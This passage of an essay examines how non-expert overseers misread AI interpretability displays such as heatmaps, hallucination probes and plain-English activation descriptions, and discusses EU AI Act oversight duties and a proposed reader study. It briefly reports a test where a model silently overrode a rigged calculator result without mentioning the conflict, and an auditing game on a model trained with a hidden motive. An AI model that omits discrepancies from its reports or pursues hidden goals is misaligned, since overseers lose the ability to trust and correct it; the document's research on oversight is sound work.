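| 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

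With a more accurate model, most of the marks would be false alarms, even though the probe would be no worse. A clinician who had learned to trust the yellow marks on a weak model would have to relearn how much to trust them. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider the probes too unreliable for use in products.

The colours could also confuse readers. In the published example, green underlines mark details that the labelling system classed as supported, red underlines mark those it classed as invented, and yellow shows the probe's score. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three colours. Anyone used to traffic lights might take yellow for a grade between green and red, although it comes from a different source.

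### Descriptions in plain English

A written description seems to avoid the problem, since readers don't have to learn what a colour means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the vector at a token in words. A second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible, and the rebuilt vectors capture about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

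The reward doesn't require a description to be true, and many descriptions contain invented details. One description, written for a prompt about a hungry rabbit, included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true than claims that appear once. Anthropic's researchers therefore read for themes and check important findings with other methods.

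Used this way, the descriptions have been valuable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

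A newcomer could easily read intent into these descriptions. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. At the token where it misreported the calculator's result, the description referred to deception. Someone who read only that description would probably have concluded that the model set out to deceive. The researchers found no such references at earlier tokens, so they concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

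Readers can also make the older mistake of taking a highlight as a sign of importance. In the paper's interactive examples, the highlighted tokens are the ones with a description to open, and the highlight doesn't show how much a token mattered. A reader who has just been looking at a heatmap might not realise this. The researchers also added some of the emphasis inside the descriptions.

The main risk here is over-reliance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, contrasts it with earlier tools whose results "trained researchers need to carefully interpret", and warns that the new descriptions can be wrong. Neuronpedia introduces them to the public as a way to read "a model's internal thoughts in plain English". Reading them well still takes training, but that isn't obvious from the prose, whereas an unfamiliar heatmap at least looks as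 if it needs explaining.

### Who the overseers are, and who has tested the tools

Non-expert overseers include doctors who use AI to help with diagnoses, caseworkers who decide on visas or benefits, recruiters, teachers, and people who check conversation transcripts for harmful behaviour. They usually know their own subject well. A doctor can judge a claim about a drug but has no reason to know what a feature is. Few doctors will ever open HeadVis, and they are much more likely to see a word highlighted in yellow or a written summary.

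*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes one of the few interpretability tools made for newcomers. ELIA supplements heatmaps and other diagrams with explanations written by a language model. The next table compares it with the tools above.

| Tool | Intended users | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| HeadVis | interpretability researchers | case studies of four heads |
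| DECODE | interpretability researchers | three experts labelled features |
| Detector by Dugan and colleagues | reviewers, instructors, compliance officers | a language model rewrote texts |
| Probes by Obeso and colleagues | users of long answers, such as medical or legal ones | detection rates on labelled answers |
| Written descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | auditors | real audits, and an auditing game for AI agents |
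| ELIA | developers, domain experts, policymakers | 18 students answered questions |

Only the tests of DECODE and ELIA measured how well people other than the developers could use the tool, and none of the participants was a doctor, caseworker or professional transcript reviewer. It seems to be common not to test such tools with outside users. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) presents a way of showing people which words matter, but its checklist marks research with human subjects as "not applicable".

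### What European law expects of them

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must design them with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people overseeing them to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and two of these are directly relevant to displays.

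Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and it mentions interpretation tools as something that can help. A heatmap could be such a tool, but the article doesn't require one or set a test of whether readers understand it. Still, if caseworkers regularly misread a display that the provider supplies, and misjudge the system's output as a result, it is hard to see how the display helps meet the requirement.

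The other is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough. When Rhodes and Castel warned students that type size doesn't affect memory, their bias about type size shrank but persisted. That was a different bias in a much simpler task, so the result is only a reason to test whether warnings about automation bias work.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reader can catch a careless mistake, but if both have learned from the same screen that red means "guilty" when it means "similar", they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

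These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, it is 2 August 2028.

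The delay gives providers time to find out how people read their displays. Before the postponement, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) had examined how to check compliance. Having a person on duty doesn't guarantee much by itself. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

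### Do the earlier findings carry over?

The loudness mistake probably transfers least. The students were reading human speech, an older kind of network had chosen the enlarged words, and a typed answer has no volume to recover. But overseers may still interpret a display according to what they are looking for. A reviewer who is checking a transcript for deception and sees a shaded word or the label "dishonesty" is in much the same position as a student looking for anger. Nobody has tested this, however.

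Errors in judging amounts are more likely to carry over to today's tools. Feature dashboards and probes shade the background of words by degrees. Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues tested this kind of shading, and word length distorted people's ratings in all five of their experiments. The same could happen whether the colour stands for attention, a feature or doubt. ELIA still uses size, drawing more active features as larger circles, so readers again have to choose between comparing widths and comparing areas.

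Time pressure could make these errors worse, because readers rely more on first impressions when they have no time to revise them. The experts in the DECODE study spent between half a minute and just over a minute on each item, after a 30-minute tutorial and years of relevant work. A caseworker with a queue of applications may have no more time than that and none of the training.

Most people who use these tools today are specialists who know what an attention weight or a feature is. They are less likely to mistake which property a display shows, but the other failures are still possible. The expert who rejected a good label because they had read it too early understood the display. Most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed also failed to question a suspicious spike in a chart.

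A newer objection is that people may soon stop reading these displays. In the auditing game, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic, agents with written descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without them. An agent that receives scores as numbers can't be misled by a long word or a strong colour, so those biases would matter less in such audits. Over-reliance would matter more, because a person will still read the agent's report and could mistake a misleading description in it for a finding.

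The most practical objection is that a legend might be enough. ELIA offers some support for this. Its 18 users were computer science undergraduates, mostly with little or moderate experience of language models, and they answered three multiple-choice questions about each of three pages. Novices got 95 per cent right and experts 100 per cent, even though the heatmap received the study's lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5.

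But the students had much more than a legend to guide them. Each diagram came with a written explanation, which may have let them answer some questions without reading the diagram, and they often asked the person running the session for help. Eidt and Feldhus report no comparison with a group that had no explanations. They found no significant link between experience and score, but with 18 people, only a fairly strong correlation of about 0.47 or more would have been significant.

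The explanations also had faults. An automatic check confirmed only 181 of their 204 claims about the heatmaps (89 per cent). A fixed legend written by a person would avoid such errors, and for some of these tools it could be very short. HeadVis's could explain to newcomers that a coloured token draws heavily on a single token, and that pointing at it shows which one. That would probably stop them from crediting "monster" with what "fluffy" contributed. It would not help them with the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", because the information about Zambia isn't visible in the text.

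## How can a display be designed and tested so that readers understand it?

Designers can choose a display by asking users which version they find helpful. Carvallo and colleagues did this in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* with five medical experts from different specialties, who sorted research articles by type of study, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews, on Epistemonikos, a platform for medical evidence. A browser extension showed a transformer's prediction and marked the words in the abstract according to their attention weights, averaged over the heads of the final layer.

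Each expert labelled 200 articles. The attention appeared as background colour, as darker or lighter letters, as a bar under each word, or not at all. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful they found the marked words and the model's displayed probability. They also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, on which higher scores mean more strain.

| Display | Helpfulness of marked words, by article type | Mental demand | Frustration |
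|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | not rated | 46.1 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 2.1 to 2.6 | 37.2 | 30.3 |
| Letter brightness | 2.0 to 2.3 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 1.6 to 1.8 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

The experts rated bars least helpful, although in theory bars should have done best because people judge lengths more precisely than shades. The experts rated the stated probability above 4 on average with every display.

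These ratings partly reflect how good the model was. Its precision and recall averaged 0.97, so an expert who accepted its prediction was nearly always right and had little need for an explanation. The marked words could therefore have received low ratings even if everyone had read them correctly.

### Liking a display and understanding it

Carvallo and colleagues asked experts how helpful the marks were, but not what they thought the marks meant. An expert who thought a dark word was important to the medical findings, rather than to the model, could have given the same rating as one who understood the display.

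People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *Tailoring the visual communication of climate projections for local adaptation practitioners*, Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues (2015) surveyed 162 people in Germany and the UK who help local areas adapt to climate change. They tested how well these people understood several graphs and asked how well they thought they understood them. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021), a review of research on forecast displays, reports that actual and perceived understanding were largely uncorrelated. Perceived understanding was closely related to whether people liked the graph.

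Newer research on AI displays has the same gap. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven displays, with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the predictions rose by about a quarter of a point. A text heatmap got the highest score for understanding, 4.26 across both conditions. But no question checked whether participants had understood correctly, and the students who were pleased to learn about volume from enlarged words might well have agreed that they understood the model too.

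Five readers are also too few to establish a preference. The 1,000 ratings reflect the tastes of only five experts. Even if all five preferred background colour to bars, that could be chance, because five people choosing by coin flip would all agree about one time in 16.

Asking five readers what the marks mean can reveal a common misunderstanding. If a third of all readers would misread a display, a group of five will include at least one of them 87 per cent of the time. For a mistake that only one reader in twenty makes, the chance is 23 per cent. A developer with access to five doctors should therefore use them to find out what can go wrong, since five are too few to estimate how often it does.

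### Legends that rule out the wrong meaning

The most detailed evidence on legends comes from weather forecasts. Joslyn and Savelli showed people a forecast temperature in the middle of a bracket that marked the range the temperature had an 80 per cent chance of falling within. A prominent legend defined each number. Even so, 36 per cent of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low, because they were used to seeing highs and lows on weather websites.

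Joslyn and Savelli tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the forecast, but the error rate hardly changed. When they replaced the bracket with a short text giving the same numbers, 94 per cent of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly. An attention display could likewise use a sentence such as "The model drew most on 'fluffy' when it processed 'monster'". Such sentences work for one or two words but not for a whole page.

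A legend may work better if it rules out the wrong meaning as well as giving the right one. Hurricane maps often show a cone that widens along the storm's forecast path because the forecast becomes less certain, but many people think it means the storm is growing. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which participants read that the cone's width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm". Fewer of them thought the storm was growing than in a group that did not get this instruction.

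For a transcript with enlarged words, the legend could read, "Larger words drew more of the model's attention. Size does not show how loudly anyone spoke." The second sentence matters most to a reader looking for signs of a raised voice. It could also suggest loudness to a reader who would not otherwise have thought of it, which is one reason to test the legend before relying on it.

Ruling out a wrong meaning doesn't always stop readers from adopting it. Joslyn and Savelli added a line to the bracket display that showed where the real daytime high and night-time low were, and people kept making the same mistake. Some readers may not look at a legend at all. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025), a study of where people look on charts, found that skilled readers paid more attention to titles and axis labels than novices did, so the people who most need a legend could be the most likely to skip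 it.

Experts, too, sometimes need to be told what a display's colours mean. In a study that Joslyn and Savelli cite, professional weather forecasters saw a map on which stronger colour meant that rain was more likely, but a third of them thought it meant more rain. An overseer could make the same mistake with a display that colours doubtful words, and think a dark word marks a serious error when it only marks a likely one.

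### Choosing a mark and a scale

If readers already associate a mark with something else, the designer can choose another mark. Some of the transcript readers suggested using type size for loudness, and in a speech transcript it may be best to use size that way and show attention differently. Designers don't seem to think much about such choices. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text and charts, notes that most papers with highlighted text don't discuss the reasons for using that kind of highlighting.

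The survey also mentions tools that mark errors and warnings with wavy underlines, as spelling checkers do. A wavy line would be a bad mark for attention because readers would look for a mistake in the word. It would suit a display of possibly invented facts for the same reason. A thin dotted underline has a less fixed meaning in a transcript, though on a web page it can look like a link.

It is hard to predict how readers will interpret a new mark. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), a report for the US National Weather Service, describes an attempt to replace the hurricane cone with animated icons. People no longer confused the forecast with the storm's size, but they thought the animation showed time passing.

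The scale needs as much care as the mark, because stretching each text's scores to fill the same range can make a small lead look large. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* notes that, in studies of line charts, changing an axis affected what people concluded. A page of enlarged words lacks the numbered axis that lets chart readers check the scale.

A fixed scale from 0 to 1 hides most differences in long texts, so another option is to compare each weight with an equal share of the total. In a text of $n$ tokens, an equal share is $1/n$, so the ratio is

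$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{1/n} = n\,w_i$$

A tool could print words at 12 points if their weight is less than twice an equal share, at 15 points if it is two to five times an equal share, and at 19 points if it is higher. In "the fluffy blue monster", "fluffy" would stand out because its weight of 0.50 is twice an equal share. It would not stand out in the near-even version, where its weight of 0.26 is only 1.04 times an equal share. Most readers can tell the three sizes apart because they differ by at least 25 per cent, and each size has the same meaning in every text.

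This scale gives up fine distinctions that readers would probably misjudge anyway. It doesn't solve the problem of attention sinks, the tokens that collect attention without contributing much. If the first of 100 tokens has a weight of 0.8, the other 99 average about a fifth of an equal share, and the page could show one large word at the start and nothing else. That would be accurate about the weights, but the reader would learn very little from it.

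### Marks outside the words

Placing the marks outside the words can remove errors that are hard to correct when the words themselves are marked, as Schuff and colleagues found with bars and adjusted colours. The medical experts' bars were directly under the words, where they may have been harder to ignore while reading.

*The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that readers recognize a word more slowly when there are marks near it or when the word itself is changed. Enlarging words therefore has this drawback too. The margin may be a better place for marks that an auditor needs only occasionally. For example, one bar per line could show where to look more closely, and the auditor could then open the scores for single words in that line.

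Readers should be able to turn off the marking, whatever form it takes. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with lawyers and other legal experts who tried a tool that fades the less important words of a text. Some valued it for getting through dense passages quickly, but many worried about missing small words that can change the meaning of a clause. They also wanted to know how the tool decided what to fade, and one suggested a way to restore the faded text. An auditor could likewise miss the word "never" if a display leaves it small while enlarging "opened" and "file".

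### Practice with feedback

Using a display can teach people things that reading its key doesn't. In Joslyn and Savelli's research, people made fewer mistakes with the temperature bracket after their first attempt. In a second experiment, the researchers read the key aloud at the start, but this did not reduce errors. They suspect that people have to answer questions using a forecast before they understand it.

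Practice with highlighted text has had smaller benefits. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained people to spot fake hotel reviews. In most versions of the training, participants judged ten reviews. After each one, they saw the right answer and the review's text, with words in red if a model associated them with fake reviews and in green if it associated them with genuine ones. Participants then judged 20 new reviews without help and got about 60 per cent right, only slightly more than a group without training. The model got 86 per cent right.

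Even so, 74 per cent of participants called the training useful. The version that combined examples with written guidelines got 90 per cent approval, but the people who received it did no better than the others.

In a second experiment, all participants had this training, and some kept the highlights while judging the new reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. Blue highlights, which showed how important a word was but not which verdict it supported, made no significant difference. Attention weights and word size also don't show which verdict a word supports.

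Feedback can't make up for bad scores. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap marked that stretch with varying accuracy. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

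| Overlap of the heatmap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The group that saw fully correct heatmaps was doing better than chance by the seventh practice line. The other three groups never clearly beat chance during practice. But even with correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted its answers well described the wrong pattern. An auditor who learns to predict a model this way may still give a false explanation of it in a report.

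Practice with enlarged words in a transcript should address readers' likely mistake of reading size as volume. Readers could guess which words the speaker said loudly and then hear the recording. Someone who expected a shout at the largest word and heard a murmur would have good reason to drop that assumption. A developer could add a few such questions to the tutorial. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts with AI help, participants could start only after answering every question in a short comprehension quiz correctly.

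### A test of size against colour

None of this shows whether readers of AI displays would understand colour better than size, or whether a legend would remove the difference. The following hypothetical experiment could test both questions.

Participants read transcripts of people talking to an AI assistant. A small model has sorted each conversation into "needs review" or "fine", and the display marks the words that affected its verdict. The researchers train this model to rely on a word that should be irrelevant, such as "regards", much as Adebayo and colleagues trained one to rely on the background of dog photographs. They then delete each word in turn and record how much the verdict changes. The marks show these changes rather than attention weights, which might misrepresent what the model relied on and so lead participants to a wrong answer even if they read the display correctly.

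Each participant sees only one kind of display because, as Joslyn and Savelli point out, someone who has learned what the marks represent from one display or question will carry that knowledge to the next. The participant numbers in the table come from the calculation below.

| Display | Legend | People who see real scores | People who see random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger words | no | 163 | 163 |
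| Larger words | yes | 163 | 163 |
| Coloured words | no | 163 | 163 |
| Coloured words | yes | 163 | 163 |
| Plain text, 326 people | no | – | – |

The researchers first point to the most strongly marked word and ask, "What does the marking on this word tell you?" They must not mention the model or importance, since that would give away the answer. Two people then sort the replies without knowing which display each participant saw. In the study by Baer and colleagues, two coders agreed on 173 of 200 open answers before discussing the rest, so this is feasible.

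Some replies will be ambiguous, such as "it shows emphasis", and participants given a legend may copy it. A second question deals with both problems: "Did the speaker say this word more loudly than the words around it?" The right answer is that readers can't tell from the display. Participants who copied the legend but still take the enlarged word to be loud would probably answer yes.

In the final task, an audit, participants predict whether deleting a certain word would change the model's verdict. The researchers already know the answer from running the model. Participants also say whether they would approve the model for use. The answers of those who see plain text show how well readers can do with common sense alone.

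Testing the display with random scores shows whether readers learn from the marked words or just trust the model more when they see marks. In an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people followed the model's verdict 78.7 per cent of the time with real highlights and 73.4 per cent with random ones. Both figures were significantly higher than without highlights, so much of the effect did not depend on which words the display marked.

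Testing with random scores also helps explain why readers mistake a word's size for loudness. If badly chosen enlarged words cause the mistake, more readers should mention loudness or emphasis when the scores are random. If readers make it because they are looking for signs of a speaker's voice, the quality of the scores should matter much less.

### How many readers it takes

Suppose that 65 per cent of people understand the enlarged words without a legend and 75 per cent with one. The lower figure is close to the 64 per cent who did not misread the temperature bracket. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need

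$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.65\times0.35+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.75-0.65)^2} \approx 325$$

independent answers in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The two products measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. A rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take roughly four times as many people, because the difference is squared.

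The experiment needs 1,630 people: 326 for each of the four combinations of mark and legend, and 326 for plain text. Pooled across the combinations, 652 people would see real scores and 652 would see random ones, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points. Testing whether a legend helps size more than colour would need a larger sample. Detecting a 10-point gap between those two benefits would require about 650 people per combination, twice as many as planned.

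Asking each person more questions is cheaper than recruiting more people, but ten answers from one person are not ten independent answers. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the ten are worth

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.2} \approx 3.6$$

independent ones, and the audit task would need about 91 people per condition. This doesn't help with the open question, which only works the first time.

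Researchers also have to guess the correlation before they collect data, and such guesses can be wrong. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per condition, assuming that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With fully correct heatmaps, it was 24, because some people worked out the rule and others stayed near chance. Partly for this reason, Baer and colleagues could not tell whether the drop from 69.0 to 62.5 per cent was real.

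Few organisations could recruit 1,630 caseworkers or doctors, so the main experiment would have to use lay people. A smaller group of real overseers could then answer the same open question to see whether they make the same mistakes.

If readers do as well with coloured words and no legend as with enlarged words and a legend, colour is the safer choice, because some readers will skip the legend. If the legend helps readers answer the loudness question but their audit answers are no better than with plain text, they have understood the marks without learning anything useful about the model, and another legend wouldn't fix that.
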